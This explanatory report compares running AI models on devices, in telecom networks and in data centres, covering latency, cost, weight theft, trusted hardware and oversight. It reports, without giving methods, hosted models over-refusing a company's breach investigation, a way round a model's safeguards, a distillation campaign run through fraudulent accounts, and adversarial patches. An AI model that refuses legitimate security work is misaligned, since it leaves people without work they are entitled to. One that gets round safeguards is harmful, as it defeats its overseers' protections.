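# Edge AI in devices, robots, telecom networks and critical systems: where inference runs and what that means for security

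## What edge inference is and where it runs

Inference is the process of running a trained AI model on an input to produce an output. Training, which is long and costly, usually takes place centrally, but inference can run on any machine with enough memory and computing power. Edge inference runs on or near the device where the data originate, rather than in a distant data centre. In guidance from July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives smartphones, industrial controllers, drones, smart sensors and medical diagnostic devices as examples. Most of these devices still rely on a remote service for model updates, monitoring or help with harder requests.

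The best-known chatbots run in large data centres. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give four reasons for moving some of that work to the network edge in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*: a long network path adds delay, sending records to a remote server can breach privacy law, video and long documents are expensive to transmit, and a remote service is unusable when the connection fails. However, models at the edge run on hardware that is smaller, more varied and harder to guard.

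### What a model does when it answers

A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. A small language model has a few billion weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so their theft hurts the model's owner. While the model processes an input, the computer also produces activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Weights stay the same between requests, but activations depend on what the user typed or what the camera recorded, so leaking them can hurt the user.

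A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The computer first runs the whole prompt through the model, then runs every layer again for each new token. Each pass requires reading the weights from memory, so the chip's memory bandwidth (how many bytes it can read per second) often limits the speed of the answer. To avoid recomputing the earlier text, the computer also keeps some intermediate results in memory, and this store grows with the conversation. A trace of the conversation therefore stays in the memory of whichever machine runs the model, at least until the request ends.

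Model size is the other obstacle. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights needs about 140 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. That is more than a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip can hold, and far more than a phone can.

Engineers shrink models by quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. For example, a weight of 0.432 might belong to a group whose largest weight is 0.7. Four bits allow 16 values, enough for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. If each whole number stands for a step of 0.1, the computer divides 0.432 by 0.1, rounds the result to 4 and stores it. To use the weight, it multiplies 4 by 0.1 and gets 0.4, an error of 0.032. Storing all 70 billion weights this way cuts the model from 140 gigabytes to about 35, plus a little for recording the step sizes. Most of the small errors do limited harm, but Chen and colleagues warn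 that output quality tends to drop more on prompts that need factual accuracy or several steps of reasoning.

### Five places for one request

Suppose a maintenance worker in a factory photographs a pressure gauge with a phone and asks whether the reading is normal. The answer could be computed on any of five machines.

The nearest place to run the model is the phone itself. In June 2026 Apple described two language models that run on its devices. The smaller has 3 billion weights. The larger has 20 billion, uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time, and requires Apple's most capable chips. If such a model can read the gauge, the photograph can stay on the worker's phone. Likewise, a robot with its own computer can keep its data on board if its model can do the task.

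A server on the factory's premises is the next step out. It can hold a larger model and serve the whole workforce, and the photograph still stays on site.

A request that leaves the premises crosses the "last mile", the link between a customer and the network operator, and first reaches the cell site, where the antenna stands. The Linux Foundation's *Open Glossary of Edge Computing* (2020) places computers at this level typically within 15 kilometres of the radio equipment and assigns them work that needs a response within roughly 1 to 30 milliseconds. An operator's regional site is larger and farther away, and suits work that can tolerate 30 to 100 milliseconds. Operators often name these sites by their distance from the operator's core network, so the regional site is the "near edge" and the cell site, though closer to the user, is the "far edge". Cell sites also have less power available.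 In an announcement carried by RF Globalnet (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia offered one processor for power-constrained cell sites and another for an operator's higher-capacity switching offices.

The fifth place is a distant data centre, which has the most computing power and the longest network path.

| Place | Who owns the hardware | Who can touch it | Who can update the model |
|---|---|---|---|
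| Phone or robot | The user, an employer or a robot operator | The owner, and anyone who borrows, finds or steals it | The maker, app developer or fleet operator, if the device is online and accepts the update |
| Server on the premises | Usually the business that uses it | Its staff, contractors and some visitors | The business, or a supplier with remote access |
| Cell site | Usually the network operator | Field technicians, and an intruder who gets past the lock | The operator or its supplier, remotely |
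| Regional site | The operator or another firm that rents space | The owner's technicians and the building's staff | Whoever runs the service on those servers |
| Distant data centre | A cloud or AI company | Authorised staff | The provider, centrally |

*Breaking Down the Edge Continuum* (Rinehart, 2020) draws the main dividing line at the last mile: customers tend to own and run the hardware on their side, while operators and cloud companies own the hardware on the other side and share it among many customers, which puts unrelated customers on the same machine. At a regional site, the building often belongs to a separate company that leases space to many tenants. These are the usual arrangements, but contracts can change them.

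Ownership does not always bring physical control. A cell site may belong to a large operator with a professional security team, but it is unstaffed most of the time. Sending a technician there is called a "truck roll", and the Linux Foundation lists its cost among operators' concerns. A phone is nearly always with someone, but the company that made the AI model on it has no say over who that is.

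### Copies of a model and pieces of a model

Many products run inference in more than one of the five places. A hybrid deployment answers some requests locally and sends others to a server. Apple's system, the best-known consumer product built around on-device AI, has two models on the device and three on servers. It relies on distant data centres for its hardest work, and the most capable server model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

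In split inference, one machine runs the first layers of a model and sends the resulting activations to another machine, which runs the rest. *Rethinking Edge-Device Collaborative LLM Inference for 6G AI Edge* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system that splits a language model of 8 billion weights in this way. A small computer of the kind used in robots ran the first of the model's 32 layers, and a nearby server ran the other 31. For a prompt of 200 tokens, about a kilobyte as plain text, the device had to send 2.3 megabytes of activations. The first token of the answer took 367 milliseconds to arrive, and the upload took nearly half of that time. When the server ran the whole model, the first token arrived in 73 milliseconds.

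Splitting the model therefore did not make inference faster in this test. Its advantage is that the raw text stays on the device, but this protects less than it may seem to. Wu and colleagues caution that someone may be able to reconstruct the input from the activations. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes this leakage as a risk that split systems often fail to address. In the test system, the server also ran the final layers, so it handled the answer in readable form. Other designs keep the first and last layers on the device and run only the middle layers elsewhere.

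The phrase "distributed inference" covers two arrangements. In one, many sites each hold a complete copy of a model and answer requests independently. Atri mainly uses "distributed" in this sense in *NVIDIA, Telecom Leaders Build AI Grids to Optimize Inference on Distributed Networks*. One of Atri's examples is Akamai, a web content delivery company that is extending its inference service across more than 4,400 locations and sending each request to a suitable one. In the other, several machines each hold part of one model and must cooperate on every answer. The simplest case is a model split between a phone and a server. Chen and colleagues also describe models divided among machines of equal rank, including a system that borrows idle computers from research groups and volunteers.

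When each site runs its own copy of the model, a thief could take the complete weights from any site, and every copy needs updating when someone finds a flaw. However, the other sites can keep running if one fails. When one model is split across several machines, no single machine has to hold all the weights, so a thief who steals one may get only part of the model. But activations travel between the machines, each participant can read or alter the data that passes through its machine, and one slow or dishonest participant can delay or corrupt the answer for everyone. If the machines belong to volunteers, the user may not know who the participants are.

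### Where an attacker can stand

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can reach it. Its size depends on the attacker's position, and six positions matter for edge inference.

- A remote attacker works over the internet, from any distance.
- An attacker on the same network has already joined, say, the factory's internal network.
- An attacker within radio range can listen to a wireless link, jam it or send false signals.
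- An attacker in front of the camera shows the model something misleading.
- An attacker holding the device can open it, copy its storage or attach instruments to it.
- An attacker inside the supply chain alters a chip, a software library or a model file before it reaches the owner.

Conventional security ratings capture part of this. OpenSSF's *Adjacent Attacker* (2024), a glossary entry, lists four positions an attacker can have: across a network, on a shared network, local and physical. These come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for rating software flaws. "Local" includes cases where an attacker tricks a user into helping, for instance by opening a harmful file, so a remote attacker can often reach that position without travelling to the device.

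The camera fits the scale badly, because an attacker can exploit it without connecting to the machine or touching it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites cases in which altered images led vision models to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles towards oncoming traffic. A printed pattern designed to cause such an error is called an adversarial patch. Moving the model to a guarded data centre does not remove this weakness, because the camera stays where it was and the patch can fool the model wherever the model runs.

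Location matters a great deal for the other positions. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, says that local inference narrows the attack surface to the device itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that local processing can expose models and data to attackers. Both are right, because the two claims apply to different attackers. A phone that runs its model offline leaves a remote attacker less to intercept, but someone who steals the phone gets the hardware, the data and perhaps the model's weights.

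### Protection and oversight

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is one defence against whoever controls the machine. It is a part of a chip that isolates code and data from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot read or change the data in use, or change the code. Those parties may include the machine's administrators and owner.

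The consortium offers these properties with "a level of assurance", and the limits matter at the edge. Its threat model covers simple physical attacks, such as reading memory chips or monitoring the wiring between them. It excludes prolonged, invasive attacks on the processor, tampering during the chip's manufacture, and attacks that only stop the service. An attacker may also infer secrets from side effects of the computation, such as its timing or power use. A TEE also does not make a model's answer correct, because it processes a photograph of an adversarial patch the same way as any other photograph.

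A distant party also needs evidence that the right software is running, and attestation supplies it as a signed proof from the hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The device measures its own software and signs the result. A verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects, and the party deciding whether to trust the device acts on the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer releases a model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that passes this test. The manufacturer may be guarding against the customer who bought the device. The proof shows which software is running, but that software may still contain an undiscovered flaw.

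Oversight, which is separate from secrecy, is the ability of a developer, an operator or an authority to see what a model does, correct it and stop it. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can log requests and replace the model centrally. Once the model is on a million phones, the company may see little of its use, and a device that stays offline can keep running an old version. Protection can also reduce oversight, since a TEE that hides a user's questions from the provider also hides misuse.

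### Three rival answers

One view is that inference should run on the device, with a server handling only what the device cannot. Supporters cite privacy, speed and independence from the network. A second view is that it should run in the telecom network. Nvidia and several operators want to place AI servers across the operators' sites and manage them as one system, which Nvidia calls an AI grid. Some would run AI on the same computers as the radio network, an arrangement known as AI-RAN. A third view is that capable models should stay in guarded data centres, where a few professional teams can monitor and patch them. Even Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who study on-device inference, acknowledge that cloud services offer a high level of security, though rules on health and financial data often restrict what customers may send there.

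The three camps disagree about how capable a model can be and still run on a phone, a robot or a cell site at a reasonable cost, and about which tasks cannot wait for a more distant machine. They also disagree about protecting users' data and model weights on hardware that an attacker may hold. The remaining questions are what an attacker could do to a robot, a mobile network or a power grid that relies on a model, and who could still find, correct and switch off that model once thousands of copies are in use.

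## The opposed cases for the device and for the data centre

### The case for the device

The case for running a model on the device rests mostly on not needing a network. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to each request, and radio links and queues add more. An extra 50 milliseconds makes little difference when a server needs four seconds to write a long answer. It matters more for live dictation or a camera that guides a machine, because these make many short calls and each one is delayed.

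A local model also keeps working in a tunnel, at sea or when a provider's service is down. This is convenient on a phone, but in a hospital or factory it can determine whether the organisation is willing to depend on the model at all, because staff need a fallback for any tool that stops working when the connection fails.

Providers usually charge businesses for hosted models by the token. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the strongest models of November 2026, gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, a request with 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output costs two cents. Fifty such requests a day cost a dollar, while an inspection camera that sends one every second costs $1,728 a day. Few people would use so expensive a model for that job, and cheaper hosted models exist, but any per-token bill grows with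 use. The owner of a local model pays for the hardware and electricity, with no fee per request.

The privacy argument for running inference on the device is that data that never leave it cannot leak in transit to or from a server, and that a provider that keeps no requests has no central store of them to lose. A single intrusion into such a store could expose the questions of millions of people. To get the same records from their phones, a thief would have to break into each phone separately or find a flaw common to all of them.

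### How far Apple takes it

The five Apple Foundation Models (AFM), a mix of on-device and server models, are a good test of how widely the idea applies. Apple built all of them in collaboration with Google.

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion weights) | On the device | General text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion weights) | On devices with Apple's most capable chips | Spoken voices, dictation |
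| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | General requests that go to a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning, operating other software for the user |

The 20-billion-weight model fits on a phone because most of its weights stay in flash storage until a request needs them. All three server models are part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. Apple says the system never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple.

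Apple's own tests suggest that small models do some jobs well. Human graders preferred the new 3-billion-weight model's answers on 45.6 percent of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 23.3 percent. The larger on-device model, which uses only a billion of its weights at a time, scored 4.15 out of 5 for speech quality, against 3.87 for the system Apple was already shipping. Graders also preferred its dictation by 44.7 percent to 17.6 percent.

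However, the server model improved more. Graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to its predecessor by 64.7 percent to 8.7 percent, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10 percent. Apple's announcement compares no on-device model with a server model, so it does not show how much quality a user loses when a request stays on the phone. Apple's division of the work is better evidence, because the company sends the hardest requests to Google's cloud despite strong commercial reasons to keep them on its own chips.

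That division weakens the case for the device because some of the most revealing requests may be among those that leave the phone. An assistant that operates other apps, for example, may need to read the user's mail or calendar. The features that depend on the server are also unavailable offline. Since this part of its service does not run locally, Apple argues instead that a company can build a server nearly as private as the phone.

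### The case for the data centre

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made much of the opposite case in 2026 while explaining whom it would allow to use its strongest models. In April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it.

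Anthropic feared what attackers would do with Mythos Preview. It first gave access to 11 partners, including Apple and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before others got the model. It later admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and in October it opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. A company can stage a release this way only while it keeps the weights to itself, because a dishonest buyer who had the model as a file could pass it on to everyone else.

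One argument for the data centre is that it can run stronger models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks carried out on a computer, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scored 24.7 percent in Anthropic's own runs, its September successor 52.6 and its November successor 74.6. Customers got each improvement without buying new hardware, whereas the owner of an older iPhone cannot run Apple's 20-billion-weight model. The Claude scores show how quickly a model on a device can fall behind if it isn't updated. They can't be used to compare phone and data-centre models, because Apple and Anthropic published results on different tests.

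Running a model in a data centre also gives its owner a chance to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security measures lists limits on outgoing data, controls on system changes and on the software that staff computers may run, and a requirement that two people approve sensitive actions. Rinberg, who has studied limits on outgoing data with four colleagues, explains that they work because weights are very large and text answers are small. If a group of servers may send out 10 gigabytes a day, it can send ten million one-kilobyte answers. A thief would need 14 days to smuggle out a 140-gigabyte model, or three and a half days after quantising it from 16 bits to four, and staff could notice the traffic during that time. Such a limit cannot protect a model that runs on a phone, because the phone has to hold the weights.

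The 2025 report describes these measures as protection only against attackers other than states. Anthropic's 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists protecting its models from theft, sabotage and manipulation among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically". Anthropic keeps the weights away from customers, but other large companies control some of the hardware that holds them. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a competent espionage team inside Amazon, Microsoft or Google could extract the weights from a machine in its own company's data centre without too much difficulty, since it would have unlimited physical access. The essay does not report that any such theft has happened.

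### Why the provider has to run the model

In June 2026 Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public by selling one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone with the safeguards on. According to Anthropic, separate AI systems called classifiers check the traffic to Fable 5. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model through its answers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, and they redirected most requests related to biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, but more than 95 percent of sessions involved no redirection.

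Every step of this takes place on the provider's servers. The classifier is separate from the weights, so a customer who held the weights could run them without it. Refusals that a developer trains into the model are included in every copy, but anyone who holds a copy can retrain it to remove them. The difference between Fable and Mythos also depends on a server that identifies which account is making the request. An unguarded copy on a customer's computer gives a criminal the same capabilities it gives a vetted hospital laboratory.

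In an analysis of Anthropic's proposals for regulating open models, the law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts in principle the reasoning that nobody can revoke a download or limit how fast a model runs on someone else's hardware. Anthropic said much the same in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The argument applies less neatly to Apple. Its on-device models are stored on customers' phones, but Apple does not release them as open files, and its operating system controls which software may use them. How well this barrier holds against someone who has physical access to the phone depends on the hardware.

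Central hosting also makes repairs quick. Days after Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way round its safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Because the model was hosted centrally, users had nothing to install. The fix also flagged harmless coding requests more often, but Anthropic could reduce that error centrally too. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that newer safeguards interrupted programmers' sessions about 60 percent less often.

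The last argument for the data centre is that a provider can see misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might look ordinary in any single account, so the pattern emerges only when someone can compare thousands of them. The episode also shows a limit of the data centre's protection, because the companies obtained some of the model's capabilities even though the weights never left the building.

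### What customers give up

A provider has to keep records to compare accounts over time. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic, including that of business customers whose earlier agreements said it would keep nothing. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. This is still the kind of central store that supporters of on-device inference warn about, and many banks and other regulated businesses found the terms hard to accept.

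Anthropic made a concession within three months. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. This replaces one large store with many smaller ones. It should work well against a criminal using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the criminal. It looks weaker when the customer misuses the model, because the customer then reviews the warnings about itself. In November, Anthropic still described the system as forthcoming. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, OpenAI had already announced its own method of monitoring for misuse without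 keeping customers' prompts.

Customers of a hosted model also depend on whoever can switch it off. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and it received its last answer shortly before 9:59 that evening. Access returned on 1 July.

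Both sides can cite this episode. Recalling a product that Anthropic said was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" took less than five hours, and no phone maker could collect that many copies in an evening. But the customers had done nothing wrong, and Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. A factory that had built its inspection line on Fable 5 would have had to switch models that night and do without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, while a copy on the factory's own server would have kept running.

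A provider can also change a hosted model less visibly. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research, and reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Public complaint worked within a day of the launch, but only because somebody had noticed the restriction. The owner of a local model can at least keep a copy and check whether the model still behaves as it did last month.

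Safeguards can also block the people they are meant to help. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos describes the aftermath of a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. Commercial hosted models blocked the work, presumably because evidence of an attack resembles an attack. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on the company's own computers, finished it in hours. This is a single case reported by a critic, and Anthropic has since widened its programme for vetted security teams. The case is also weak evidence for running models on phones, since the company used much larger hardware. But it is good evidence for keeping a capable model on hardware one controls, because an investigator in the middle of a break-in cannot wait for a provider to approve an application.

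### Where the two sides contradict each other

Much of the disagreement disappears once the model in question is specified. Apple does not propose running its most demanding work on a phone. In its July statement, Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning the rest as a category. Both positions allow dictation to run locally and a model that finds flaws in every operating system to stay hosted. The remaining disagreement is about the models in between, which are useful enough that people want to run them locally and capable enough that someone might want to control them.

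The case for the device depends on a small model being good enough for most of what people ask, while the case for the data centre depends on a hosted model being better by enough to matter. A fair test would give both models the same sample of real requests from, say, phone users and factory technicians. Graders who do not know which model wrote each answer would then judge how often the hosted answer is better in a way that affects the outcome. Repeating the test every year would show whether the gap is closing. Apple's comparisons with its own older models and Anthropic's benchmark scores do not measure this gap.

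Privacy creates a sharper conflict over whether servers should keep customers' data. Apple says its servers keep nothing. Anthropic says a provider must store data for a meaningful period to find the most sophisticated misuse, because it spreads across many sessions and accounts. If Anthropic is right, a server that keeps nothing will miss such attacks, and customers must choose between privacy and detection. Investigators could test this by staging the same slow attack against a service with a 30-day central store and against one of the newer systems that leave the records with the customer. If both detect it, customers don't have to choose, and the data-centre side loses its best reason for holding everyone's requests.

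The value of central control depends on what people can get elsewhere. When Anthropic examined Amazon's report, it found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so blocking that technique on Fable 5 kept little from a determined attacker, as Anthropic argued in its own defence. Mythos Preview in April was different because its abilities were new. The relevant measure is the time between the first hosted model with a dangerous skill and the first downloadable model that matches it. In its July statement, Anthropic said that China's best models, many of which are open, are within a few months of the American ones when distillation helps them. If the delay is that short, restricting access gives defenders a few months to repair their software, and the benefit depends on how much they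 repair.

Supporters of data centres argue that model weights are safer from theft in a guarded building, while supporters of on-device AI can reply that the guards work for someone else. Companies could settle much of this disagreement by hiring outside teams to try to steal a model from a data centre and from a phone, then publishing how long each attempt took, what it cost and how much inside help it needed. Even a clear result in favour of the data centre would matter less if a thief could download a model comparable to the phone's for free.

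Fast patching favours the data centre, while the risk of the service being switched off favours the device. Patching delays and interruptions can both be measured in hours. For a hosted model, the relevant figures are how quickly a fix reaches every user and how long the service is unavailable, whatever the reason. For models on devices, the figure is how many copies still run a version with a known flaw a week or a month after the fix is released. An operator who can tolerate a two-week interruption but not a month with an unrepaired flaw should prefer the data centre. Someone running a ventilator or a power station may have to avoid both risks by using a local model that accepts central updates and keeping a way to work without any model.

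## The case for inference in telecom networks, and the doubts

Telecom operators can run AI models at their own sites, between the device and the distant data centre. The device can then stay small and cheap, and a professional team can still guard and update the model. Operators already own thousands of suitable buildings, and Nvidia wants to put AI chips in them. The plans are called AI-RAN and the AI grid.

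### Three things called AI-RAN

The radio access network (RAN) is the set of antennas and base stations that connects phones to a mobile network. Companies apply the name AI-RAN to three uses of AI in the RAN. *AI-RAN Reality Check*, a post on the blog of the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc, criticizes the industry for never agreeing on a definition.

In the first use, AI tunes the radio network itself. Customers get a better connection, but the operator doesn't sell them any AI. Engineers have traditionally given every site much the same fixed rules. A model can learn how signals behave around a particular mast, then aim the radio beams and schedule the phones accordingly. It can also put equipment to sleep in quiet hours. Yigal Elbaz, a vice-president at the US operator AT&T, claimed efficiency gains of 20 to 30 percent from newer models of this kind, according to MarketBeat. De Looper's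 *The CPU vs. GPU debate has come for the AI-native cell tower* reports that the research firm Mobile Experts has tracked capacity gains of the same size in early field trials.

In the second use, other AI workloads share the radio network's computers. An operator must buy enough computing power for its busiest hour, so some of it is idle the rest of the time. At a T-Mobile laboratory in Seattle, Nokia and Nvidia ran 5G radio software, chatbot queries and video captioning on a single server. TelecomLead's *Nokia and NVIDIA Accelerate AI-RAN Commercialization to Power 5G Evolution* describes this test and one by the Japanese operator SoftBank, whose software gives spare capacity to other companies' AI tasks. Sharing also creates a security risk, because another company's program then runs on the machine that carries phone calls.

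In the third, the operator sells AI services, such as analysis of a shop's camera feeds, from its radio sites. The AI server may stand next to the radio equipment but share no hardware with it.

An operator can adopt the first use without the others. Most of the dispute is about whether it should also buy graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, and install them near its antennas.

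### The AI grid

In March 2026 Nvidia and six other companies announced a broader plan for AI grids. The six are AT&T, T-Mobile US, the cable operators Comcast and Charter (which trades as Spectrum), the content delivery company Akamai, and Indonesia's Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. According to TelecomTV's *Nvidia plots AI grids with operators, partners*, an AI grid can use any kind of site in a fixed, mobile or content delivery network, provided that fast links connect the sites.

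The software that manages the grid tracks which sites have free chips and which models each site holds. When a request arrives, it picks a site based on the delay the customer will accept, the cost, and any rule about where the data may go. If a site fails, the software restarts the model elsewhere. Nvidia says the software also tries to send a request to a site that already holds intermediate results from the same conversation, which saves computation.

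However, Washburn (2026), in *Telcos Monetizing Digital Fabric for AI*, an analysis for the research firm Omdia, points out that the software can choose only among sites on the operator's own grid. It cannot send a request to a cloud company that could do the job more cheaply, or to another operator with a closer server. An operator that builds its grid on Nvidia's chips and software also depends on one supplier.

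The grid can start in larger buildings than AI-RAN can. Computers that process radio signals must be within about 10 to 15 kilometres of the antenna, or the network cannot synchronise its transmissions and hand calls from one mast to the next. AI-RAN shares those computers with AI, so it needs AI chips at or near the masts. Inference separate from the radio work has no such limit, and many operators are starting the grid at wired sites that already have space and power.

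### What the operators hope to gain

Much of the attraction is the property that telecom operators already have. Atri estimates that the world has about 100,000 network data centres, with enough spare power for more than 100 gigawatts of new AI capacity "over time", or about one megawatt per site. Spectrum says it has more than 1,000 sites with hundreds of megawatts between them, which averages less than a megawatt each. Even a few hundred kilowatts in a building with a fibre connection is valuable when AI companies are short of power and space.

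Whether the chips pay for themselves depends on how busy they are. Fierce Network's *The telco edge opportunity is real(ly complicated)* uses a price of $40,000 for one GPU. Spread over four years, that is $1.14 an hour before electricity. Each working hour costs $1.43 if the chip is busy 80 percent of the time, and $11.42 if it is busy 10 percent of the time. A large data centre can keep its chips busy by pooling requests from a whole continent. A small site has only local requests unless the grid sends it work from elsewhere, and a distant data centre could do that work too.

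AI-RAN offers a way round this problem. If the radio network needs the GPU anyway, its idle hours cost the operator little more than electricity. Nokia is betting that the radio network will need it. In July 2026 it announced a commercial AI-RAN platform, with which it aims to more than double the data carried on the same radio spectrum by 2028, but it did not supply a full price list, according to Futurum Group's *Nokia’s AI-RAN Platform Puts a Number on the Software-Defined RAN Bet*. Ericsson, Nokia's main Western rival, says that no improvement in radio performance inherently requires a GPU. If Ericsson is right, AI customers alone have to pay for the chip. Each company is defending the kind of chip its own products use, so measurements from working networks would be better evidence than either company's opinion. Kirby (2026), in *Nokia’s AI-RAN strategy needs real-world results, transparent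 TCO and deep vendor partnerships*, says most operators will want such data, and clear total costs, before they are convinced.

Operators have a better argument with video, because it uses so much bandwidth. In an illustration from Nvidia, 1,000 high-resolution cameras streaming to a central data centre put tens of gigabits per second on the long-distance network. If each camera instead sends low-resolution video to a nearby site at about 2 megabits per second, the total is about 2 gigabits per second, and most of it stays in the region because the site forwards only alerts. When someone needs to look closely, an AI model enlarges the picture. The model partly guesses the missing detail, so it could get a licence plate wrong. A server on the customer's premises would save the same traffic, but a city with cameras at hundreds of junctions has no single location for one.

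Operators can also promise to keep data in the country. Indosat plans to run Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian-language models, on sites across Indonesia. Washburn considers this kind of national service one of the better fits for the grid, since operators already work under strict regulation and can prove their compliance with certificates. But any data centre inside the border would meet the same legal requirement, so this is a stronger argument for domestic companies than for small sites.

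Inference in the network may still make sense for machines too small or too cheap to carry a large chip. T-Mobile's *NVIDIA, T‑Mobile and Partners Integrate Physical AI Applications on AI-RAN-Ready Infrastructure* (2026) proposes moving heavy computation from cameras and robots to the nearest network site. A $40,000 chip makes little sense in a $500 drone, but if 40 drones could share one at a cell site, it would cost $1,000 per drone. T-Mobile has demonstrated a delivery robot called Maggie whose speech software ran entirely in the network.

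Speech is a forgiving test because a late reply, unlike a late movement, won't make a robot hit someone. Fran Heeran, who runs the telecom business of the software company Red Hat, told Fierce Network that moving critical intelligence off the device "is madness". Nvidia's own partners seem to agree about the most urgent work. In October, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia showed a system in which the robot handled real-time perception and movement itself, while network sites adjusted its model and coordinated it with other robots. Small machines may still need help with slower tasks, such as planning a route. Measurements are needed to establish how much delay a robot can tolerate when it moves.

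### How much delay a nearer server removes

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of fibre, so moving a server 200 kilometres closer saves 1 millisecond in each direction, or 2 milliseconds per round trip. The real saving may be somewhat larger because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays.

Discussing AT&T's network in March 2026, Elbaz said that high-performance computing is spreading to every American metropolitan area and that there may not be much value in extending it to the far edge "just to save another millisecond or two milliseconds of latency" (IEEE ComSoc, *Is the “far edge” a bridge to far to cross*). This argument applies less well to a country such as Indonesia, where the nearest large data centre may be on another island.

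T-Mobile's Salim Kouidri has argued that delay could decide whether a connected car stops at the traffic light or in the middle of the junction. But at 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels less than 3 centimetres in 2 milliseconds. An overshoot of 10 metres would require about 720 milliseconds of extra delay, and choosing a regional site over a cell site cannot add that much. A congested link might, but then it would be better to keep the braking decision in the car.

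For most uses, the model's computation takes far longer than sending data over the network. Atri, speaking on the same panel as Kouidri, estimated that the network accounts for less than 5 to 10 percent of the round-trip time in most applications. If a spoken answer takes 400 milliseconds to begin, cutting 2 milliseconds shortens the wait by half a percent. A faster chip or a smaller model would usually help more.

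Nvidia nevertheless reports a substantial gain from a test by Comcast. Comcast ran a small voice model from the start-up Personal AI on four GPUs, first in one central cluster and then spread across four regional sites. The goal was to begin each answer within 500 milliseconds, because conversation feels sluggish beyond that. In normal traffic, the regional sites were 54 milliseconds, or 13 percent, faster. This implies that the central cluster took about 415 milliseconds, so it also met the goal. In the busier scenarios, the gap grew to between 92 and 229 milliseconds.

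Distance alone can hardly explain these gaps. Fibre would add 54 milliseconds to a round trip only if the central cluster were 5,400 kilometres farther away than the regional sites, nearly the distance from New York to London. Nvidia attributes the gaps to shorter queues as well as shorter distances. Queue length depends on how many chips are available and how evenly the software spreads the work, and a central data centre can improve both.

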